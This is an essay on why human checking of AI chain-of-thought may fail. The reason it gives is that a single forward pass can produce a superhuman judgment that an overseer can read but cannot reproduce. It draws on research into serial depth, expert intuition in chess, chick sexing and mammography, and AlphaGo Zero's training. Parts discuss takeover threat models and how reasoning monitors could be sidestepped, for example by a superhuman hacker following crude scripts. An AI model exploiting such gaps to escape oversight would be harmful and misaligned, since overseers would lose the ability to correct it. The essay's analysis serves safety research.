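# Superhuman single-step judgments and the checking of AI reasoning by people

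## The argument and the terms it needs

Large language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, usually write out some reasoning before they answer a hard question. Much of the effort to keep these systems safe depends on that written reasoning. If a model has to reason in readable text, an overseer (the person or team that reads and judges the reasoning) can follow it and intervene when it turns towards something harmful.

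Having people check a model's written reasoning can fail even when none of the reasoning is hidden. A single line may contain a judgment better than any person could make. The overseer may understand every word of that line but be unable to reach the judgment independently or check whether it is correct. This can happen even though the network does very little step-by-step work between one word and the next. Explaining why requires a few facts about how such networks run.

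### One pass through the network

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, a computer runs the text so far through the network's layers once, from first to last. This run is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is called its chain of thought.

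Each layer does a huge number of small operations in parallel, but it has to wait for the layer before it, so within a pass information travels only from earlier layers to later ones. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model writes a token and reads it back, which is why *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of thought as working memory. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, one token carries roughly 17 bits, about the size of a single number in the network's internal state, which holds thousands of such numbers. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 post from the research group Aether, lists this gap among the reasons developers might one day stop using text for reasoning.

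Serial depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but these can be done in parallel in three rounds of four, two and one, so the sum has a serial depth of three. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so a million numbers need only twenty rounds.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this idea into a measure for whole networks. They picture a network as a circuit of simple operations on one or two numbers each. Its depth is the longest path from input to output, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Counting layers would be simpler, but engineers do not agree on what counts as a layer. Opaque serial depth is the longest path that avoids readable text. In a standard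 transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, every written token cuts the path, so an hour of written reasoning has the opaque serial depth of one forward pass. For a transformer with L layers, D numbers in its internal state at each token and T tokens of text, that depth grows in proportion to

L × (log T + log D)

Depth is proportional to the number of layers and increases only slightly when the width doubles. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth of between 4,490 and 11,662 elementary operations for Google's Gemma 3 models. *13 Arguments* uses a coarser unit, counting multiplication by a whole matrix as one step, and gets a depth of 470 for the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, which has 94 layers with five steps in each.

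A single-step judgment is an answer or choice made in one such pass, with no written working and no search through alternatives. Writing a sentence like "approach B looks more promising" takes several passes, but if no working comes before it, the choice itself is made in the pass that produces "B".

### Roger's argument from depth

In March 2023 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger built a case for cautious hope on the shallowness of the forward pass. He called his claims the Translucent Thoughts hypotheses:

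1. The first AI systems able to automate all cognitive tasks will have language models at their core.
2. No single forward pass of such a model can find an effective plan to defeat humanity.
3. The models will solve complex tasks by writing English text, whether as working for themselves or as prompts for other models.

Roger gave the whole package a probability of around 20% if such AI arrives before 2030. In the arithmetic behind it, he counted about one serial step per layer, so a pass contains about as many steps as the network has layers. Writing multiplies that number by the number of tokens written. He admitted that the product is an overestimate, since most tokens carry no useful intermediate result. But even if only one token in ten does, a text of 4,000 tokens gives the model 400 times the serial steps of one pass.

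Roger estimated that networks would have at most 2,000 layers before 2030. He started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 80 layers, and assumed that the number of layers grows roughly as the 0.3 power of a network's size. A network some 40,000 times larger would then have only about 24 times as many layers. Roger called the extrapolation highly speculative. He compared the 2,000 steps with human thought. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and a person needs minutes to think up a complicated deception, which comes to more than 100,000 steps in a row. On this reasoning, a network would have to use written text to work out a plan to take over the world, and somebody could read that text.

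These claims date from 2023. Models can now do much more in one pass, but the depth has hardly changed. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that depth closely follows layer count across models with public weights and has grown slowly over recent years. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of GPT-6 Astra, the company's September 2026 model, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

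This report relies most on Roger's treatment of skipped steps. In August 2022, Tamera Lanham had proposed making language models think out loud and using that reasoning to oversee them. Lanham wanted the reasoning to be authentic, which included writing down every important step and ensuring that the written steps produced the answer. Roger thought these two demands overrated. He argued that spelling out everything a model can do in one pass would severely limit the model, and that nobody can say exactly what counts as a step. He also thought it unnecessary. In his view, opacity is fatal only for a task like planning a takeover, which is too long for one pass, so the model would have to write out some of the steps whichever ones it skipped.

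In the safe system that Roger sketched, the parts would also do what the best humans can already do, but faster and on a larger scale. His three hypotheses do not establish this property. When the system came up with a new concept, the overseers would pause it until they understood what the concept meant and where it had come from. The sketch therefore requires that a person be able to follow every jump between two lines of text, but the arithmetic shows only that each jump contains few serial steps.

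### A table learned by heart

Multiplication shows how different those two things are. Most adults can recall that seven times eight is 56 from a table they learned at school. Almost nobody can recall the product of 4,738 and 6,295. The school method requires sixteen small products, then carries and column sums, each of which depends on the one before, and most people need paper to reach 29,825,710.

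In principle a person could learn a bigger table. A table covering every pair of four-digit numbers would have 81 million entries, and one for twenty-digit numbers would have about 8 followed by 39 zeros, more than any brain or computer could hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, in general, a shallow circuit can compute any function by using a giant lookup table, but the circuit's size grows exponentially with the length of the input. They had to write a size limit into their definition to exclude such tables. Low serial depth therefore limits what a network can work out afresh, but hardly limits what it can have stored beforehand.

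Language models use both routes within a pass. A review of Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes part of a lookup table inside the network, an internal feature that responds when the two numbers to be added end in 6 and 9 and pushes towards an answer that ends in 5. A pass can also include a short calculation. *A geometric calculator inside a neural network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, traces how the small model Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. In one pass, the network turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.

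Long multiplication is harder for these networks, but not simply because it takes too many steps. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that an idealised transformer needs a chain of thought at least proportional to the length of the numbers to give even one digit of their product. Yet mathematicians have long known shallow circuits for multiplication, so the task itself does not require great depth. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares two networks and finds that the one with ordinary fine-tuning fails at multi-digit products, while the other succeeds after training that began with written steps and gradually removed them until the network did the intermediate work internally. What a network can do in one pass therefore depends on its training as well as its depth, and a task that once needed written steps may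 later be done without them. Sheffield and colleagues note that moving written steps into the forward pass like this does not change their measure of depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve the general problem of planning a sequence of actions under uncertainty. Sheffield and colleagues add that complexity theorists do not expect a modest increase in width to make up for missing depth in general. Roger's second hypothesis is therefore fairly well supported for tasks like these.

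### The challenge, premise by premise

Suppose that a laboratory asks an AI system for a research plan. The chain of thought describes two approaches, A and B, with their costs and what others have tried. Then comes the line "approach B looks more promising", and the rest of the plan spends three years and most of the budget on B. The challenge to step-by-step oversight is that this line may be beyond the people who read it. It goes as follows:

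1. A forward pass contains few serial steps.
2. It is also very wide, and training has shaped its weights on more data than a person could read in a lifetime.
3. So a single pass may yield a judgment better than anyone's, where the judgment consists in weighing many things at once.
4. The judgment appears in the chain of thought as one line.
5. The overseer sees the line, understands it, and cannot regenerate it.

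The first two premises are compatible, as the sum of a million numbers shows. Suppose the promise of a research approach depends on a million faint cues, each with its own weight, such as a turn of phrase in the literature or a resemblance to methods that later failed. A network thousands of operations deep can easily weigh and add them, since this takes only about twenty rounds of addition. A person who took one cue per second would need eleven and a half days without sleep, and would first have to know the weights.

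The argument depends most on its third premise, which is qualified with "may" because depth and width show only that a network has room for such a judgment. One can object that a network trained to imitate human writing has no obvious reason to surpass the writers. One reply is that no single writer has read what all of them wrote. Another is that training can go beyond imitation. It can reward results directly, and programs for the board game Go train the findings of long searches into the network. A second objection is that comparing A with B may be a calculation, in which one has to think through what would go wrong in the second year and what would follow from that. If so, a network will do it badly in one pass, however much it has stored. It takes evidence to tell which kind of task a given judgment is. A system that beats the best people at one kind of judgment is locally superhuman,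 whatever its abilities elsewhere.

An overseer can ask for reasons, and the model will write some, but it writes them in later passes. They may be good reasons for choosing B and still have little to do with what produced that choice in the earlier pass. If a million faint cues produced it, no paragraph could list them. In an extreme case, *Bongard* (2026) presents a network for what it calls machine intuition, which can judge a document or another AI agent's next step without generating any tokens.

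All three of Roger's hypotheses can be true and the challenge still applies. The AI has a language model at its core, no pass contains a takeover plan, and the complex work happens in English. The line about approach B contains no coded message. But the AI would write the same five words whether its judgment was excellent, mistaken, or biased towards B by some quirk of training, so the overseer can't tell from them which it was.

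Ought, a research organisation working on oversight, saw part of this early. Its *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published in April 2022, argued for building AI out of steps that humans understand. Ought wanted to trust AI conclusions for the same reason that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work. No one had flown one before, but the engineers understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it. Ought also expected the worst failures where a model can keep extensive knowledge from people, on the scale of whole branches of science that they cannot follow, and thought that limited computation and limited neural memory would lower that risk. A forward pass has only the first of these limits, because its computation is short but its memory is enormous.

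### The exception that Roger allowed

Roger listed several ways his second hypothesis could fail. Most concern depth: new architectures, many more layers, or plans that need only a few thousand steps. Another is that an AI radically better than humans at hacking or manipulation might not need advanced planning at all. It could do enormous harm by following simple heuristics, even ones as crude as those the early language model GPT-2 used when it wrote science fiction about an AI takeover.

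This is a large concession because the safety case relies on the inference that if no pass can plan a takeover, a takeover must leave a readable plan behind. A superhuman hacker with a crude script breaks that inference, because the script may be visible but look unremarkable, while the danger lies in the quality of each move. Korbak and colleagues, including Roger, repeated the worry in more general terms in 2025. They wrote that some dangerous tasks may need little reasoning, and that fewer tasks will require a model to write out its reasoning as models learn to do more internally.

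The line about approach B is a milder case because it involves no attack, but it also rests on the fact that strength in a single pass can substitute for planning.

### Visible, readable, reproducible, checkable

A reasoning step can have four properties that discussions of oversight often treat as one. It is visible if its text reaches the overseer. It is readable if the overseer understands what it asserts. A line in Chinese, for example, is visible to an English speaker but usually not readable. A step is human-reproducible if a person could have produced it given the same information. It is checkable if people can establish whether it is correct, even if they could not have produced it.

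A person may be able to check a result without being able to reproduce it, or reproduce it without being able to check it. If a computer splits a sixty-digit number into two factors, a person can multiply them by hand and be certain the answer is right, even with no realistic chance of finding the factors that way. Anyone can forecast which countries will be allies in thirty years, but nobody can check the forecast today. The judgment "Approach B looks more promising" is visible and readable. If the challenge is right, it is not reproducible, and whether it is checkable depends on things outside the text, such as whether the laboratory has the resources to try both approaches.

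Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured something close to the two middle properties. Their legibility score measures whether a human can follow the text, and explicitly excludes whether the reasoning is right. Their coverage score measures whether someone with the user's expertise could get from the text to the same output without adding any non-trivial step. Five models from 2025 scored between 97% and nearly 100% on legibility and between 95% and 99% on coverage. A language model assigned these scores, and it graded only correct answers to difficult test questions. Many such questions have a derivation that the model can write down, while a choice between research approaches may have none. The scoring rules also give full coverage to a model that openly says it guessed at a multiple-choice question, since the text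 then reports all the reasoning there was. It is unclear how such a rule should score an openly stated hunch that happens to be better than any expert's.

Readable text can also mislead people about how it was produced. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people with university degrees the chains of thought that two models had written for easy arithmetic problems. For a marked sentence, participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change it if deleted. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The test is peculiar because, in the paper's own illustration, the correct answer is the filler sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and deleting it seems to change what the model wrote next more than what it had worked out. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether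 people can judge if an argument holds, but it does show that following a text and knowing what influenced it are different skills.

### Three grades of irreproducibility

A step can fail to be human-reproducible in three grades, and the research plan shows how much they differ.

1. Not at the same speed. A good scientist would also settle on B, after a month in the library. The model took a fraction of a second. An overseer with a budget can live with this by picking some lines at random and paying people to redo them.
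2. Not with unlimited time. The scientist has everything that the model had in front of it, and as many years as she likes, and still does not arrive at B, because nothing she knows how to do leads there.
3. Not even after training. She studies thousands of past choices between research approaches, learns how each one turned out, practises with feedback, and still cannot match the model.

"The same information" has to mean the information in the prompt, such as the plan, the data and the attached papers. If it included everything the network had seen in training, a person with unlimited time could study all of that too, and the last two grades would no longer be distinct.

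The three are not equally easy to establish. The first requires only a stopwatch. The second requires giving real experts generous time and showing that they still do worse than the machine. Few experiments do this, since most compare a machine with people who are in a hurry. The third is the hardest to prove, because a training course that fails may simply have been a bad one.

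## Human experts who judge well and cannot say why

People make single-step judgments too. A chess master looks at a board and a good move comes to mind. A radiologist glances at an X-ray and feels that something is wrong. At Roger's rate of a millisecond per neuron, a half-second glance allows about 500 sequential steps, which is close to the depth of a large language model, counting each whole-matrix multiplication as one step. Neither expert can list those steps. People who speak of a network's "intuition" borrow the word from cases like these, which psychologists have studied for about eighty years.

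Herbert Simon, who worked on both chess psychology and early AI, thought that intuition was "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". In his account, a cue in the situation leads the expert to something stored in memory, which supplies the answer. Kahneman and Klein (2009) endorse this account in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*.

### What a chess master sees in five seconds

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players think, and at first found very few differences. Masters did not consider more moves or look further ahead. They started with better moves, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones. De Groot did find a large difference in memory. After seeing a position for five seconds, masters could rebuild it almost perfectly, and players below master level could not.

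Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They showed each player a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked the player to rebuild it on an empty board. Of about 25 pieces, the master put around 16 on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the same pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

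So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that the master saw groups of pieces, which they called chunks, where the beginner saw single pieces. They found the boundaries between chunks by timing the players, who put down a few pieces in quick succession, paused for two seconds or more, and then put down a few more. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three very familiar kinds: chains of pawns, the usual defensive arrangement around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour. The master recognised the game in four of nine extra positions within a second, but recalled those positions hardly any better than the other five.

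Kahneman and Klein report that a chess master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. On this account, players come to perceive what they once had to work out by slow, deliberate reasoning. A similar change happens in a neural network when training moves steps it used to write out into its forward pass.

Some details have held up less well. Chase and Simon expected the master to remember the same number of chunks as the other players, only larger ones, but the master also remembered more of them. When Gobet and Simon tested the theory again in *Expert Chess Memory*, their masters used much larger chunks than the master in the 1973 experiment. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* explains that experts have some advantage even on random material. The 1973 experiment had only three players and a handful of random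 boards, so it could easily have missed this advantage.

The experiment also does not fully support the conclusion, because remembering where the pieces stand is not the same as knowing what to do with them. To find out how much of a master's playing strength comes from recognition, researchers have to take away the time for anything else.

### Playing with little time to think

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, sometimes played half a dozen grandmasters at once, with far less time per move than in a tournament. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, calculated that his rating in these games was only slightly lower than usual. They took this as evidence that a grandmaster can play well while looking ahead much less than usual.

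The drop was about 100 points. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) doubted that Kasparov would have called it slight, since it would have taken him from first in the world to around tenth. On the chess rating scale, a player with a 100-point advantage should score about 64% against the weaker player. Kasparov playing fast would therefore have lost clearly to Kasparov playing slowly, but would still have beaten nearly everyone else.

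Blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, provides similar evidence on a larger scale. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) found that blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings, a correlation of 0.9. Players who are good at slow chess are therefore very likely to be good at fast chess too.

That correlation only compares players with one another, and everybody could play far worse at blitz without changing the order. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts’ superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) used a chess program to score the move each player first preferred and the one they settled on after thinking. Extra thought improved the choices of both experts and weaker players, on both easy and hard problems. Van Harreveld and colleagues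 looked at games on an internet server and in world championship matches, and found that the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well as the time limit shrank. They concluded that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones.

Blitz does not remove search either. Five minutes spread over forty moves is seven and a half seconds a move, and a grandmaster can look some way ahead in that time. Researchers can switch off search completely in a chess-playing neural network, but not in a person. The human evidence supports the fairly modest conclusion that recognition accounts for a large part of chess skill, and that even the players with the best recognition choose better moves when they also calculate.

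In chess, unlike in many other fields, people can often check a brilliant move that they could not have found, because they can play out what follows. Kahneman and Klein remark that Kasparov and Bobby Fischer saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find for themselves, but that weaker players could recognise that an idea was sound once someone led them through it.

### Fifty-five million chicks

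The chick sexer is the favourite example of an expert who cannot explain their judgments. Egg producers want to remove male chicks as early as possible, since males eat feed and will never lay, but a cockerel's comb appears only after about a month. In a day-old chick, the visible difference is a pinhead-sized bump inside the vent, which sexers call the bead. A sexer opens the vent with thumbs and forefinger, looks for about half a second under a bright lamp, and puts the chick in the male or female tray. Professionals sort around 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) describes their claim that in many cases they have no idea how they do it and just see that a chick is male or female.

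A well-known textbook contained a figure with 18 pictures of the relevant anatomy, males on one side and females on the other. The psychologist Irving Biederman had looked at it on and off for almost two decades without finding the difference. Several colleagues had also tried, and all but one admitted they could not find it.

For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years. They watched him work and asked him to circle the important part of several pictures. Once they knew where to look, they found a simple contrast in the bead, which bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this was the difference.

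They then tested whether the contrast was enough to teach people. Thirty-six students and academics with no experience of chicks sorted the 18 pictures by intuition and got 60.5% right. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a single sheet of instructions, which described how to find the bead, between or just above the ends of two large lobes near the bottom of the picture. It compared the male's bead to a ball or a watermelon, and the female's to an upside-down pine tree or something flattish. This half sorted the pictures again, in a new order, and got 84% right. The other half sorted them again without the sheet, and their score fell from 59% to 54%.

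Five professional sexers, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72% on the same pictures. The novices had also started to make the professionals' mistakes. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 before the instruction to 0.82 after it.

These results do not show that a minute's reading can replace 24 years of practice. The pictures came from articles about rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals had ever seen a photograph of what they examined at work. With a live chick, a sexer can press and release the bead to see its shape from changing angles. In at least one photograph, a hollow bead looked like a bulging one, and all five professionals got it wrong. Weighting the pictures by how common each type is raises the professionals' score to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%, both well below what a hatchery demands. The novices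 had also learned nothing about handling a live bird.

The sexers estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, and then two to six years to reach their best, which was above 99%. Most of the later learning concerned rare types in which the bead doesn't show the usual contrast. One sexer counted 45 types of each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand. The rare types mattered because mistakes were expensive. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each bird sorted correctly and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything.

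The skill therefore combines a rule that fits on one sheet of paper, which covers most birds, with a large memory for odd cases. The sexers could partly describe the rule, since some called males "round" and females "pointy", but none recalled seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results, so nobody had needed to work out the rule.

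A judgment may therefore have a short explanation even if the expert who made it can't give one. Someone else may be able to find it, perhaps by doing little more than asking the expert where to look.

### Other explanations that outsiders found

Kahneman and Klein describe a similar case in newborn intensive care. Experienced nurses could tell when an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Interviewers went through specific incidents with them in detail and compiled a list of signs. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers confirmed the list with nurses at a second hospital and turned it into a training course.

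Sometimes a formula that explains an expert's judgments is more accurate than the expert. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a weighted sum of the 11 test scales to that person's judgments. On new patients, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Kahneman and Klein see only one plausible reason, which is that people give different answers to the same case on different days and a formula does not. Whatever the formula left out made the clinicians less accurate on balance, though they may well have felt that each diagnosis drew on something no formula could capture.

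The best-known phrase in this area comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." He called such knowledge tacit, and gave the example of recognising a face among a thousand others without being able to say how. The phrase can mean that the person who has the skill can't put it into words or, more strongly, that nobody can. The chick sexers, the nurses and the clinicians all fit the weaker claim, but none of them supports the stronger one.

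### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists who read mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer, often say that an image looks bad before they have found anything in it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, tested these hunches and then tried to explain them. They showed experienced radiologists a mammogram for half a second, replaced it with a white outline, and asked for a rating from 0 (certainly recall this patient) to 100 (certainly normal).

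They scored the ratings with a standard measure of how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Hits are the share of cancer cases that the radiologist flags, and false alarms are the share of healthy cases flagged by mistake. The function z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and a d′ of 1 means about 69% correct for someone who makes both kinds of mistake equally often. The radiologists scored 1.14 when they saw both breasts of the same woman. *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016), an article in BWH Bulletin, a newsletter from one of the hospitals involved, put their accuracy at about 75%. But when the radiologists had to mark where the abnormality was, they did no better than chance, even when they were confident that there was one.

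Evans and colleagues examined the obvious explanations. Radiologists did not need to compare the two breasts for differences caused by a tumour, since they scored a d′ of 1.16 when they saw only one breast. They also did not appear to be reacting to dense tissue, a known risk factor, because their ratings had almost no correlation with the density ratings that other radiologists gave the same images. When a woman had a tumour in one breast and radiologists saw only the breast without the tumour, they could still tell it from a healthy woman's, with a d′ of 0.59.

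In one further experiment, the radiologists did nearly as well as usual when a filter left only fine detail, and much worse when it left only coarse shapes. In another, they saw small patches, each about an eighth of a breast. On tumour-free patches from cancer patients, d′ was between 0.33 and 0.40, so each patch carried a weak signal. If these signals are independent and equally strong, their combined d′ grows with the square root of their number, so eight patches would give a d′ of about 1, close to the score for a whole breast.

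This looks like a small human version of the million faint cues in the research-plan example. Each piece of tissue carries very little information, but the radiologist somehow combines cues from all over the image within half a second. That would explain why nobody could point to the cancer, since the judgment did not come from any one place. Telling a beginner to "look at the fine texture everywhere" would be accurate but not much help.

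More time doesn't seem to help either. Raat, Farr and colleagues (*Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, 2021) gave radiologists either half a second or as long as they liked to view each image, and found no consistent difference in their performance. The images included mammograms that had looked normal at the time, from women who later developed cancer. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (*Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, 2018) had already shown that radiologists can detect something in such images.

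Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, tried to teach the skill to 15 people without medical training, in nine sessions of 720 mammograms each. After every image, the participants learned only whether they had been right. Their average d′ rose from 0.27 to 0.38, which was not a statistically reliable gain, and a week later it was back at 0.26. Nine of the 15 improved more clearly, but they too had lost most of the gain a week later. People learned far more from a minute with the instruction sheet for chicks than these participants did from nearly 6,500 mammograms. Radiologists have the skill, so people can learn it, but radiologists have no way to pass it on in words.

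The signal is also weak. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* reports that when 39 radiologists rated the same images on two occasions, only 13 agreed with their own earlier ratings well enough to meet a minimum standard of reliability, and different radiologists agreed poorly with one another. Nobody suggests diagnosing cancer from these first impressions. An explanation for them may still be found. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* reports that texture measurements a computer takes across the whole image partly predict radiologists' impressions. That would be a kind of explanation, but a person could not apply a long list of texture statistics by eye.

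### When an intuition deserves trust

If neither the expert nor anyone else can explain a judgment, there may still be grounds for trusting it or not. Daniel Kahneman had spent a career documenting the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had spent one studying fire commanders and others whose intuition works. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In their view, an intuition is skilled only if it meets two conditions:

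1. The environment is regular enough to offer valid cues to what is going on or what will happen.
2. The person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues.

Chess, burning buildings and sick infants meet the first condition. The stock market mostly fails it, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed the price. Long-range political forecasting also fails it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked experts' forecasts for many years and found them no better than those of people who simply read the newspapers.

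Some environments are worse than random because people learn the wrong lesson from them. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to come down with typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients.

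An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is sound. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how each would turn out. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein argue that confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, whatever its quality. A skilled intuition feels the same to the expert as a baseless one. Expertise is also uneven. An auditor may be excellent on unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud, and may not notice that the first skill doesn't extend to the second.

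Both conditions concern the history of whoever makes the judgment, so an overseer can apply them without understanding the judgment itself. An overseer deciding what to do about the line "approach B looks more promising" would first need to establish whether the success of a research approach depends on anything that already shows in the plan. Some of it surely does, but how much is hard to know. The overseer would also need to establish whether the model's training included many such choices along with their results. A language model has read about far more research than any scientist has, but scientists mostly publish the approaches that worked. A model that learned from their papers may have had little feedback on the approaches that failed, and may have learned what successful research sounds like when people write about it afterwards.

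## Go: what the network knows before it searches

A Go program learns under conditions that few human experts get. The rules never change, every game ends in a win or a loss, and the program can play millions of games against itself. Go therefore easily meets the two conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for skilled intuition. Engineers can also switch off the program's search and measure how well it plays with one forward pass per move.

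In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying the last empty point next to it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the number of legal positions at about 1 followed by 170 zeros, with roughly 250 possible moves at each turn. No lookup table could hold them all, so a network has to judge most positions by their resemblance to others.

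An early way to train such a network was to have it copy people. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a 12-layer network on professional games to predict the expert's next move. It was right in 55% of positions, about as often as a strong player ranked 6-dan. Without searching, it won 97% of its games against GnuGo, an older program that did search. But a network trained this way learns what people play, including their mistakes. To play better than they do, it needs better moves to copy, and a search can supply them.

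### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. It had first learned by imitating human games, whereas its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and the rules. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the new program's strength to learning from itself, the strongest player available, so that human knowledge no longer limited it.

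The program has one network, which produces two outputs in a single forward pass. The first is a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move. (A network, or part of one, that does this is called a policy network.) The second is a value, a forecast of who will win. The larger version of the network has 79 layers with learned weights, almost as many as the 80 in Chinchilla, the language model on which Roger based his estimate.

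Training repeats the following loop:

1. The network takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability.
2. A search starts from those probabilities and runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated, and the network evaluates that position in one pass.
3. The program counts how many simulations went through each possible first move. These counts, turned into shares, are a new and usually better set of probabilities, and the program picks its move from them.
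4. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends. For every position it saves the search's probabilities and the eventual winner.
5. Training adjusts the network's weights so that its two outputs come closer to what the program saved.
6. The next round of games uses the adjusted network, which makes the search stronger too.

A round consisted of 25,000 games, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). A new network then had to beat the best previous one by a margin of 55% before it took over generating games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped this contest in AlphaZero, a more general version that also plays chess, and kept updating one network (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

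Step 5 minimises a quantity called the loss, which is the same in both programs:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

- z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's forecast of it. The first term is therefore large when the forecast was badly wrong.
- p is the network's list of move probabilities and π is the search's list. The middle term multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, adds up the products and reverses the sign. It is smallest when the two lists are identical.
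- θ stands for all the network's weights, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The small constant c sets how strongly training discourages large weights.

### One move, from 2% to 40%

Suppose the network gives a routine move in the corner a probability of 70% and an odd-looking move in the centre 2%. It spreads the other 28% over the rest of the board, with less than 2% for any one move. The search then chooses which move to try in each simulation by comparing scores. A common form of the score is

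Q + k × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions reached through the move, and P is the probability the network gives it. N is the number of simulations so far, n is the number that tried this move, and k is a constant. A move scores well if it has led to good positions, if the network gave it a high probability, or if the search has tried it relatively few times.

Suppose k is 1, untried moves have a Q of 0, and the corner move leads to positions that the network values at +0.1. The first simulations all go to the corner move. The centre move's score grows with √N and overtakes the corner move's after about 80 simulations. The search then tries the centre move and keeps selecting it often, because the network values the resulting positions slightly higher, at about +0.14. By the end, 640 of the 1,600 simulations have gone through the centre move, 720 through the corner move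 and 240 through all the others, so the search's probability for the centre move is 40%.

The middle term of the loss, with the other moves treated as one, is now

−(0.40 × ln 0.02 + 0.45 × ln 0.70 + 0.15 × ln 0.28) ≈ 1.92

If the network's probabilities matched the search's, it would be 1.01, the lowest it can be. Training pushes each move's probability up or down according to the difference between the two lists, so the centre move, with a difference of 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38, gets the largest push. Each push is small, but after many of them, on this position and others like it, the network gives the centre move about 40% in one pass, before any search.

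The next search from such a position no longer uses 80 simulations before it tries the centre. It can use them to explore what happens afterwards, and the network then learns from the results. After many rounds, a single pass through the network reflects far more looking ahead than any one search of 1,600 simulations could do.

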